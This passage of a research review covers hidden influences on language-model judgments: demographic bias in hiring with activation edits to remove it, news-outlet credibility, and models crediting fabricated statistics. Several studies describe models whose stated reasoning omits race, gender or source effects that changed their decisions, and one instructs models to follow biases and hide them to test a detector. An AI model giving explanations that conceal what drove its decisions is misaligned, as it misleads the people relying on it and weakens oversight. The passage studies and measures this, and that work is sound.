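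Wherever the added details produced gaps, they favoured Black and female applicants, but not all models favour these groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The direction of the gaps reversed across model generations. The one model that favoured names associated with White applicants also favoured male names.

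### What the reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the applicant's name changed its decision. None of the reasoning for these decisions cited a demographic factor.

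In one such pair, Williams and Baker have the same engineering degree and the same career in military and government IT. Claude accepted Williams, saying her core skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected Baker, citing his government experience and the outdated format of his CV. It had also criticised the format of Williams's CV, but did not reject her for it.

A single flipped decision is weak evidence of bias, because any small change to a prompt can change the outcome in a borderline case. The stronger evidence is that more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other. The model's failure to mention race or gender is not very surprising, because the prompt had told it not to consider them, and citing them would have shown that it had broken that instruction. But the model may not have been hiding anything, since it could have written a plausible justification without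 any information about what changed the decision.

The omission also differs from the one in the study of prompt writers' warmth and competence, where the models did not state the unfavourable impressions that the probes picked up. Here, the model states its evaluation of the applicant and gives reasons, but leaves out something that influenced the evaluation.

### Neutralising race and gender in the activations

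To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used short invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, from an earlier discrimination test by Tamkin and colleagues (2023). The procedure runs separately at each layer, and for race it has four steps:

1. Take the difference of means between the texts about White people and the texts about Black people, using the activations at all positions.
2. Divide each entry of this difference by its standard deviation so that highly variable entries don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
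3. Compute where each group's average lies along $u$ and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation to that midpoint along $u$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and both entries have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is (2, 0), so $u$ is (1, 0), and the midpoint of 3 and 1 is 2. An activation of (2.8, 4) becomes (2, 4). Every other activation also gets a 2 in the first coordinate, so that coordinate no longer distinguishes the groups. The second coordinate is unchanged. Removing the direction entirely would set the first coordinate to 0, which is far from both averages. When Karvonen and Marks removed directions entirely, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

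Adding the edit to the instructions brought the average race gap below one point in all four open models, where the instructions alone had left gaps of up to 11.6 points. The averages somewhat understate the remaining gaps. In Gemma-3 12B, the edited gender gap averaged 0.7 points in favour of women, but it was 5.4 points in favour of women under one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men under another.

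A further test showed that the race direction covers more than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit was built from texts that signalled race in other ways, yet it changed this preference to gaps of 2 points and 1 point in the opposite direction. A college also indicates prestige and region, but an edit aimed at race probably would not remove a preference based on those.

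General performance fell only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Mistral's score dropped by 0.1 points, Gemma-2's by 0.5 and Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points, from 73.2% to 69.5%. With the plain prompt, overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

The changes were larger with Meta's details. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting the bias, but this doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, it accepted about 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both. If the edit had only corrected the bias, the new rate should have been between the two original figures, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. Editing random directions by the same amount would show how much of that leniency comes from simply disturbing the activations.

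### An encoded trait is not an encoded verdict

The experiment is good evidence that the models represent an applicant's race or gender and that this affects the decision. It doesn't show that they also represent a judgment such as "this applicant is stronger", because the directions come from texts that differ in race or gender, not in how good the applicants are. The only evaluation the experiment measures is the decision itself.

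A trait could affect the decision in at least two ways. The name might raise the model's estimate of the applicant's ability, which might then lead to a yes. Or the name might make a yes more likely in borderline cases without changing that estimate. The edit neutralises the trait at every layer, so it would close the gap either way.

To tell these apart, researchers could train a probe for ability on CVs with different qualifications, then check whether changing only the name changes the probe's reading. If it does, they could hold that reading fixed while leaving race untouched. If the gap persisted, it would not depend on the estimate of ability, or at least not on the part the probe measures.

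Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, had models choose between two applicants by answering "1" or "2". They changed one demographic label on the first applicant's CV and measured how far this moved the activation at the last position along the direction that favours "1" over "2". This shows at which layers the label starts to tilt the choice, but not whether the model has formed an opinion about the applicant's ability.

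They used this measure to compare models before and after post-training. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training barely changed the effect of the labels in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect by 0.440 in favour of Black applicants and by 0.267 in favour of women, but by 0.083 against disabled applicants. The decisions followed the same pattern. Across 20 post-trained models, women had 13% higher odds of being chosen than otherwise identical men, Black applicants had 8% higher odds than otherwise identical White applicants, and disabled applicants had 6% lower odds.

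Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies demographic effects, about fivefold for gender and race. Much of this may be because the models started to use the CVs. Before post-training, qualifications explained almost none of their choices, and a model that chooses nearly at random can't favour anyone by much. Post-training also multiplied the weights on qualifications by roughly 3.4 to 4.5.

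### Searching for unmentioned factors automatically

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which traits to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations. Their method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose activations are private. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan approval and university admission. The hiring task used CVs and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks's dataset.

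For hiring, one language model read 30 of the 1,336 applications and proposed 260 factors that might matter. Another rewrote the CVs in pairs that differed in one factor, for example by replacing "Neil" with "Neila". A quality check discarded 167 factors, mostly because the rewriting might have changed something else too, and removing duplicates left 90. The tested model generated reasoning and a decision for both versions of each CV.

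A factor has to pass two tests to count as an unmentioned influence. The first concerns the decisions that flip between the two versions, and asks whether significantly more flip one way than the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 CVs, 70 succeed only in the female version and 40 only in the male version. The difference in acceptance rates is 3 points. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts of flips, gives

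$$\frac{(70-40)^2}{70+40} \approx 8.2$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. That would normally count as significant. But testing 80 factors gives chance 80 opportunities, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, and this result would fail.

The second test is whether the model mentioned the factor. GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning behind the flipped decisions cited the factor as a justification. Repeating a detail from the CV did not count. If the reasoning cited the factor in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the factor was excluded. "Unmentioned" therefore means rarely cited, which is a weaker claim than never cited, whereas Karvonen and Marks found no mentions at all.

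To check these judgments, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs on 84%. GPT-5-mini tended to mark factors as mentioned when the researchers did not, so the method is more likely to miss an unmentioned factor than to wrongly flag one that was mentioned. The 30% threshold matters little, because only 8% of the factors had citation rates between 20% and 40%. Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed a model to follow certain biases and either hide them or state them openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

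In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, without citing gender or race as a reason. The differences were 2.7 to 5.1 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job didn't call for Spanish.

Whether a model mentions a factor can depend on the task. Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications 3.5 percentage points less often when they contained grammatical errors, but it cited English quality in only 1% of the pairs in which the decision changed. In a follow-up test on hiring, English proficiency made a difference of 21.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time.

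The case closest to a judgment of credibility is a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, specifying a minority ethnicity raised Claude's approval rate by 6 percentage points, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs in which the decision flipped. The model stated its suspicion of fraud openly but didn't mention that the applicant's ethnicity could decide whether it raised that suspicion.

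## The credibility of news outlets

A model's training data contain far more about *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* than about most job applicants, including what people think of them. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao put the mastheads of eight outlets above the same articles and asked a model whether the source was credible. Changing the masthead alone could change the answer from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no. They then traced where in the network the outlet starts to affect that answer. However, they asked the model directly, so they measured a stated assessment. The evidence that outlets also sway a model in other tasks is behavioural and comes from other studies.

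### One article under eight mastheads

The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has about 7 billion parameters and processes images as well as text. Liao and Cao took six articles on uncontroversial topics, such as repairs to a reservoir and the storage of vaccines, and turned each into a screenshot of a news page. In the main version, the masthead gave the outlet's real name in a uniform style. Other versions showed the real logo, an invented name or no masthead at all. The model then had to answer "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" with Yes or No. The score is

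$$\text{cred}(x) = z_{\text{Yes}}(x) - z_{\text{No}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the screenshot and $z$ is the logit, the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it turns these scores into probabilities. The difference is the log-odds of Yes against No. If only these two answers count, the probability of Yes is $1/(1+e^{-\text{cred}})$. *The New York Times* scored +6.32, which is a probability of 99.8%, and the *National Enquirer* scored −4.59, which is 1%.

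The last column of the table shows each outlet's factual reporting score from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites. On its scale, 0 is best.

| Outlet | Log-odds of Yes | Probability of Yes | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | +6.32 | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% | 2.1 |
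| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 81% | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 74% | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 34% | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 1% | 8.0 |

The rank correlation between the model's scores and the professional ratings is 0.88, but with only eight outlets, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between the four respected outlets and the four tabloids. A model that separated these two groups but ordered the outlets at random within each would still reach 0.76 on average. The model orders the tabloids poorly, ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* and the *Mirror* above *The Sun*, the reverse of the professional order. The *Daily Mail* is the clearest misjudgment, since its professional rating is close to the *Enquirer*'s.

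The respected outlets also always appeared on a broadsheet page and the tabloids on a tabloid page. Without any masthead, the broadsheet page scored about 1 unit of log-odds higher than the tabloid page, so layout may account for about 1 of the 5.8 units between the two groups' averages. Layout can't explain the 6.1-unit difference between the *Daily Mail* and the *Enquirer*, which shared a layout.

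Logos alone produced a similar ordering, with a range of 7.1 units instead of 10.9. Liao and Cao see this as evidence that the model recognises outlets visually, without needing to read their names. That is plausible, but the BBC's logo is its three letters, so the model may be reading the name in that case.

The pattern also appeared when they translated the articles into Chinese and Spanish, and in screenshots of seven of the outlets' live websites. It was less stable when they reworded the question. Four other wordings shrank the range to between 3.3 and 4.6 units, and two of them ranked the outlets in an order that had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original ranking. The 99.8% and the 1% therefore depend on how the question was worded and can't be treated as fixed levels of trust stored in the model.

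### Following the outlet through the layers

Liao and Cao's first probe separated respected outlets from tabloids perfectly even at layer 1, and their control task suggested that it used the outlets' names as a shortcut. But names can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was also at its ceiling when they tested a probe on an outlet it had not been trained on. The probes probably also relied on layout, since recognising a broadsheet page would be enough to classify all eight outlets correctly.

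They therefore trained a second probe to predict the log-odds instead of the group, again holding out one outlet at a time for testing. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that it predicts, rose sharply in the middle of the network and peaked at 0.79 at layer 19 of 28. Layout also helps predict the scores. Guessing that each outlet scores the average of the other three with the same layout gives an $R^2$ of about 0.49, calculated from the table above. The probe does much better, so it must be using information about the individual outlets.

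To test whether the model uses this information, Liao and Cao patched activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. They ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page (the donor, $x_d$) and copied its activation at layer $\ell$ into a run on an *Enquirer* page with the same article and layout (the recipient, $x_r$). The transfer at that layer is

$$T^{(\ell)} = \frac{\text{cred}\big(x_r;\, h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}(x_d)\big) - \text{cred}(x_r)}{\text{cred}(x_d) - \text{cred}(x_r)}$$

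The numerator is how far the patch moves the *Enquirer*'s score, and the denominator is the original distance between the two outlets' scores. A transfer of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means the *Enquirer* page now scores like the *Daily Mail* page. The bottom row below converts the transfer back into the *Enquirer*'s approximate log-odds, using the averages of −4.59 and +1.48.

| Layer | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
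|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| *Enquirer* log-odds | −4.4 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 |

The effect appears at layer 19, and by layer 21 the answer has changed from No to Yes. In InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, the effect appears at about the same relative depth.

Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgment at layers 19 to 21. "Forms" may be slightly too strong, because the patching only locates where the outlet starts to affect the activation from which the model produces its answer.

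An assessment of the *Enquirer* could already exist in earlier layers at the position of the masthead, where no patching was done. The transfer of 1.00 at layer 28 is also expected, because the model computes its answer directly from the activation patched there.

Liao and Cao then broke down the layer-20 activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. Here the dictionary had 28,672 features, of which 32 could be active at once. One feature was active for *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*.

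Adding the tabloid feature to pages from *The New York Times* lowered their score from 6.25 to 2.62, and adding the other feature to *Enquirer* pages raised theirs from −4.81 to −3.19. Neither change flipped the answer. The probability of Yes was still 93% for the *Times* and 4% for the *Enquirer*.

It is also unclear whether these features represent credibility or just the answer the model is about to give. A feature that represents "answer yes" would be active for the same outlets and would change the scores in the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two by steering the model with these features while asking whether the source is *un*reliable. A credibility feature should then make "Yes" less likely.

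### The outlet against the evidence in the article

In the next experiment, each article has two versions with the same facts. The well-sourced version cites named people and public records, while the poorly sourced one relies on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table gives the average log-odds for the same credibility question.

| | Well-sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Respected outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
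| Tabloids | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When the outlet and the evidence conflict, the answer follows the outlet. In a regression that puts both on the same scale, the outlet's weight is 1.79 times that of the evidence (95% interval 1.41 to 2.36). The ratio depends on the contrasts that Liao and Cao chose, and would probably be smaller without an outlet as notorious as the *Enquirer*.

They interpret this as the model deferring to the outlet over the evidence in front of it. The model can recognise that evidence. When they asked whether the article cites specific sources, records or figures, its answer depended heavily on the version of the article and hardly at all on the outlet. But the credibility question is about the news source, not the article. A person could read one well-sourced article in the *Enquirer* and still say that the *Enquirer* isn't a credible source without ignoring the evidence,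 because one article is weak evidence about an outlet. Asking whether the article's claims are likely to be true would be a fairer test.

Steering reduced the outlet's influence. Liao and Cao added the tabloid feature while the model processed pages from respected outlets, which lowered the score of their poorly sourced articles from +1.58 to −0.76. The gap to the tabloids' poorly sourced articles shrank by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The tabloids' score stayed the same, but the model was not steered on those pages, so this does not show that the intervention is selective, as Liao and Cao claim. The model also became a quarter less sensitive to the article's evidence, so the outlet's influence relative to the evidence fell by only about a fifth. The feature also lowered the scores of outlets that had not been used to select it, such as NPR and the Associated Press, at 61% of the original strength.

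A plain instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet worked much better, reducing the gap by 89%. This may be partly because the instruction makes the question about the article.

Liao and Cao repeated the comparison with six more models. The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, and the ratios across all seven ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. A web address (nytimes.com or infowars.com) outweighed the evidence in four models. A byline naming the well-known journalist Bob Woodward, rather than "a contributor", did not outweigh the evidence in any model. One would expect this pattern if the models were answering a question about the publication.

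### Ratings on request

Models also rate outlets when given only a web address. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model didn't know the site. On the sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. The 0.50 is a better guide to the general accuracy of such ratings than the 0.88 for eight outlets, because those outlets were mostly famous and all either respected or tabloid.

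Within each model family, the larger models declined to rate more sites, and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. When Yang and Menczer told a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican, its stated ratings shifted in favour of outlets on that side. Without an assigned role, the ratings leaned towards liberal outlets.

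Seeing an outlet's content may add little to a model's assessment of its credibility. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models classify 2,286 outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, and compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The models identified 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, classified about a third of these as unreliable. When the models were given only the web address, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. These models could evidently get most of what they needed for their verdict from their memory of the outlet or from the address itself.

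Unlike the models that called nearly every user warm, these models readily gave unfavourable ratings and gave reasons for them, so the ratings are not unspoken assessments. However, a model doing another task could leave unsaid any effect such a rating has on its work.

### When the task is to choose a story

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in twelve models, using plain text instead of screenshots. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet to each, and asked the models which story had the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories, so a consistent choice reveals a preference for the outlet. The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences, while the smallest models had weak ones.

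A forced choice between equivalent stories can exaggerate a preference, because even a slight one is enough to break the tie. The more realistic test used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each event. The models had to pick one of the three articles and explain why. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they picked. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names, the models' preference for certain outlets outweighed the articles' content, and they picked right-leaning articles much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

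Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist choices. The 89% reduction in *Brand-as-Memory* came from a more specific instruction. Liao and Cao told their model to use the evidence in the article instead of the outlet, whereas an instruction to be unbiased leaves the model to work out what that means. Naming a specific goal also helped in another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritise price, one model chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

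Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which outlets they preferred, and compared the resulting rankings with those implied by the models' choices. The agreement varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between items. A model's stated assessment of a source therefore does not reliably predict how that source will affect its choices.

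That effect is unspoken when a model's explanation for its choice omits the outlet's influence. If a model picks a Reuters article "because Reuters is reliable", the explanation includes that influence. If the explanation cites only the article's balanced tone, but the model would have picked a different article without the Reuters label, the influence is omitted, as race and gender were in the hiring models' explanations. Researchers could measure this by swapping the outlet names and counting how often the explanations cite the outlet when the swap changes the choice.

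Newer models show the effect when they search the web themselves. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a source the model generally favoured and the better one from a source it generally avoided, the model selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). The figure was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both sources were neutral.

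The results may have differed in ways other than the listed requirements, but the source's name itself has an effect. Hiding the sources weakened the preference, and labelling the same result with a favoured source made the models select it more often. Supplying information that was missing from a result also weakened the preference, which suggests that the models partly use the source to infer what is missing.

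None of this behavioural work shows what happens in the activations. Liao and Cao examined activations, but only while the model was answering a question about credibility. To connect the two lines of work, researchers could record activations while a model summarises a news story that nobody has asked it to judge, and check whether the credibility direction still separates the outlets. If steering along that direction then changed how cautious the summary was, that would be good evidence that the model was using an unspoken assessment.

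### How much of the preference is warranted

An outlet's record is evidence about its next story, and a reader who can't check the facts would be foolish to ignore it. Liao and Cao write that most of the preference they found is warranted, and they don't propose to remove it. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to think about how much an outlet should count. In log-odds, it is a simple sum:

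$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \log \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{credible})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not credible})}$$

The scores in *Brand-as-Memory* roughly follow this pattern. Better sourcing raised the score by 3.29 for respected outlets and by 3.21 for tabloids, as if the model were adding about the same amount of evidence to two different starting points. Giving the outlet more weight than the article is therefore an error only if the starting points are too far apart.

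A gap of 5.8 log-odds units between a respected outlet and a tabloid would be too large if the model applied it to single stories, because it means the odds differ by a factor of about 330. If the respected outlet's stories were right 99% of the time, the tabloid's would be right only 23% of the time, which is far too harsh for a report on a reservoir repair. The gap is easier to defend as a judgment of the outlets themselves, although a model's log-odds may not be well calibrated.

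Some of the preferences are sensible. Khan and colleagues found that models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Other preferences are hard to justify. The models treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date. Loru and colleagues found that models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. They suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models rate legitimate conservative outlets lower because they resemble unreliable ones.

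A well-founded preference for an outlet is useful only if the model can identify which stories come from it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was shown the full name, but only 53% of the time when shown the organisation's genuine X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this reliance on the form of a name by inventing an identity that resembles a trusted outlet's.

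## Conflicting sources and fabricated statistics

An analyst in a company chat has no reputation in a model's training data, so a model comparing her figure with her colleagues' has to rely on what she writes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley gave six models such chats, some with fabricated statistics from the analyst. When the models reviewed her message on its own, they nearly always found the most blatant fabrication. But when they had to settle the disagreement in the chat, fabricated statistics increased her influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. The models sometimes expressed doubt about the numbers in their reasoning, but they usually relied on her anyway.

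### A dissenter in a work chat

Each chat contains four sources: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party. In one version, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a startup keeps. A partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, a customer of the startup puts it at 80%, and the analyst's figure is 49%. The chat ends with a request for an AI assistant's best estimate. The other two versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county. Some chats reverse the high and low figures or have others agree with the analyst.

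Only the analyst's message changes its style, and it does so in six ways:

- a bare claim that her model gives 49%
- a plausible method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts) with a valid 95% confidence interval of 46 to 52%
- the same method without statistics
- the same method with an impossible interval, 48.97 to 49.03%
- a specious method, meaning technical jargon that doesn't suit the task, with a statistic
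- the same jargon without the statistic

The narrow interval is impossible because 2,400 accounts can't pin down a percentage that precisely. The usual formula for the margin on either side gives

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2 percentage points, and the analyst reports 0.03 points. She would need data on more than 10 million accounts.

The other two fabrications are harder to see. The advertising experiment compares 14 regions, half with the campaign and half without. There are 3,432 ways to divide them evenly, so a test that compares the result with every possible division can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003, but she doesn't say in her message that she used this kind of test. In the disease version, she reports a correlation of 0.97 where measurement error should keep it below about 0.75, but she doesn't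 say in her message which two variables are correlated. A careful reader could therefore find both numbers suspicious but couldn't call them impossible.

The six models are Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each model answered 2,304 variants of the chat per domain, 20 times per variant.

### How far the analyst moves the estimate

Pradhan and Goley measure her influence with the Source Preference Index:

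$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. An index of 0 means that the model went with the others, and 1 means that it adopted her figure. In one chat with the impossible interval, the others average about 82, the analyst says 49, and Sonnet 4.5 settles on 52 to 55. Taking the midpoint, 53.5, the index is

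$$\frac{53.5 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-28.5}{-33} \approx 0.86$$

When no one else agreed with the analyst, making a bare claim or using specious jargon did almost nothing to help her case. A plausible method with valid statistics gave an index between 0.24 (Qwen) and 0.72 (Sonnet). With impossible statistics, the range was 0.24 to 0.67.

The 74% refers only to what the statistics add. Suppose the method alone gives an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raise it to 0.50. Impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.474. A reader who noticed the fabrication should give her no more credit than if she had reported no statistics, so the index should be 0.40 or lower.

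Disclosing a source's possible conflict of interest raised the index by only 0.018 on average, whereas adding a plausible method and statistics to a bare claim raised it by 0.445. But some of the disclosures are odd. In one disease chat, the analyst adds that the same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance detected it, which most readers would take as a credential.

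### The same statistic on its own

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models can recognise the fabrications by giving them only the analyst's message and telling them to act as a statistical reviewer. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that newer models were similarly overcritical. These models identified fabricated news as fabricated but also said the same of nearly half of genuine news, and they still followed the fabrications in their forecasts.

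The table compares these reviews with the analyst's influence in the chats, averaged over the six models. Each of the four sources shifts the estimate by some amount when it switches between a high and a low figure, and the analyst's influence is her share of the total shift. An equal share would be 25%. Unlike the 74% figure, this measure includes chats in which other sources agreed with her.

| Domain | Reviews naming the flaw | Influence, no statistics | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
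|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 99% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Marketing | 8% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 78% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The pooled 74% combines very different results across domains. In venture capital, where the models almost always recognise the flaw, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence only about 30% as much as valid ones did. Opus and Sonnet gave her exactly the same influence as when she reported no statistics. Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should respond this way, at least if the reader has no reason to suspect fraud. Models that can't recognise a flaw won't discount it, which is enough to explain the marketing result.

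The public health results are therefore the best evidence that models can detect a flaw without using that ability. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75% of their reviews, and GPT-5.4 named it in 20%. Yet in the chats, all six gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was 0.97 than when it was the valid 0.71. They seem to have taken the higher number as a sign of a better analysis.

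The comparison also changes both the input and the task. The reviewer sees one message instead of four sources and is told to look for errors, while the assistant in the chat has to give an estimate. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone, or for a statistical review of the whole chat, would show which change matters more.

### Naming the most credible source

A model might repeat the analyst's figure because it anchors on a precise number, even if it doesn't find her credible. Pradhan and Goley therefore stopped asking for an estimate and asked which source the model would rely on most. When the analyst was the only source to disagree and cited impossible statistics, the models chose her 76 to 100% of the time, compared with 7 to 36% when she made a claim without statistics. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to explain her influence.

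Here too, Opus was more discerning than the pooled figures suggest. In the venture capital chats, it chose the analyst 94% of the time when she gave no statistics and 52% of the time when her statistics were impossible. When asked which source it would rely on least, it never named her when she gave no statistics, but named her 31% of the time when her statistics were impossible.

However, as with news outlets, a model's stated opinion of a source may not match how it uses that source. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that models mostly followed whichever text was more relevant to the question and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone. They also found that the models' ratings of how convincing a text was barely matched which text they followed. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open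 models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models gave answers that contradicted their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Most of the other answers matched their behaviour but overstated the preference.

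### Doubts in the reasoning

Five of the six models, all but GPT-5.4, show their reasoning before they answer. Pradhan and Goley had another model judge whether this reasoning questioned the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst. In venture capital, the reasoning questioned the statistic in 12 to 29% of cases, depending on the model, and still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77% of those. In the other two domains, it questioned the statistic in at most 6.3% of cases and still endorsed the analyst in at least 75% of those, except for OLMo in public health, at 32%.

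The chat with an index of 0.86 is one of these cases. Sonnet called the interval suspicious, wrote "Something seems off", and then decided to give the analyst significant weight.

This is the reverse of a hidden judgment, because the model writes out its doubt but the doubt has little effect on the verdict. Someone who sees only the estimate would miss the doubt, but someone who reads the reasoning can find it without a probe.

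Endorsing the analyst after such a doubt can be reasonable, because the model doesn't know that anyone fabricated the interval. An analyst with good data on 2,400 accounts may have made an error in the last step, and her 49% could still be the best figure in the chat, so the model could reasonably keep the estimate and ignore the interval. Opus's reasoning in one public health chat is harder to defend. It suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might be a sign of overfitting and later cited the same number as a strength.

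The judge's labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers labelled 100 pieces of reasoning by hand and found doubts in 24 of them. The judge found doubts in 21, but only 13 of those were among the researcher's 24. The overall frequency of doubts is therefore probably about right, but the rate of endorsement after a doubt is less certain.

The four models that allow reasoning to be turned off still gave similar weight to valid and impossible statistics without it, so the reasoning neither causes the problem nor corrects it.

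### What the probes found

Pradhan and Goley then looked for signals of quality in the activations of Qwen and OLMo at the last position of the prompt, before any reasoning. At layer 8 of 64, their difference-of-means probe for methodological style transferred well to new domains (AUROCs of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo), while their probe for numeric validity stayed near chance. They chose that layer because the style probe transferred best there, but the validity probe didn't exceed 0.60 at any layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference.

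The style signal also passed several checks for shortcuts. The specious messages are shorter than the plausible ones, and removing the direction that tracks length lowered OLMo's score from 0.92 to 0.79. Removing the direction that tracks the density of technical terms left scores of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo. Messages in different domains share few words. But the plausible messages include more detail about the data, such as the 18 months of records or the eight treatment plants that supplied wastewater samples. A probe could be detecting this detail instead of whether the method suits the task.

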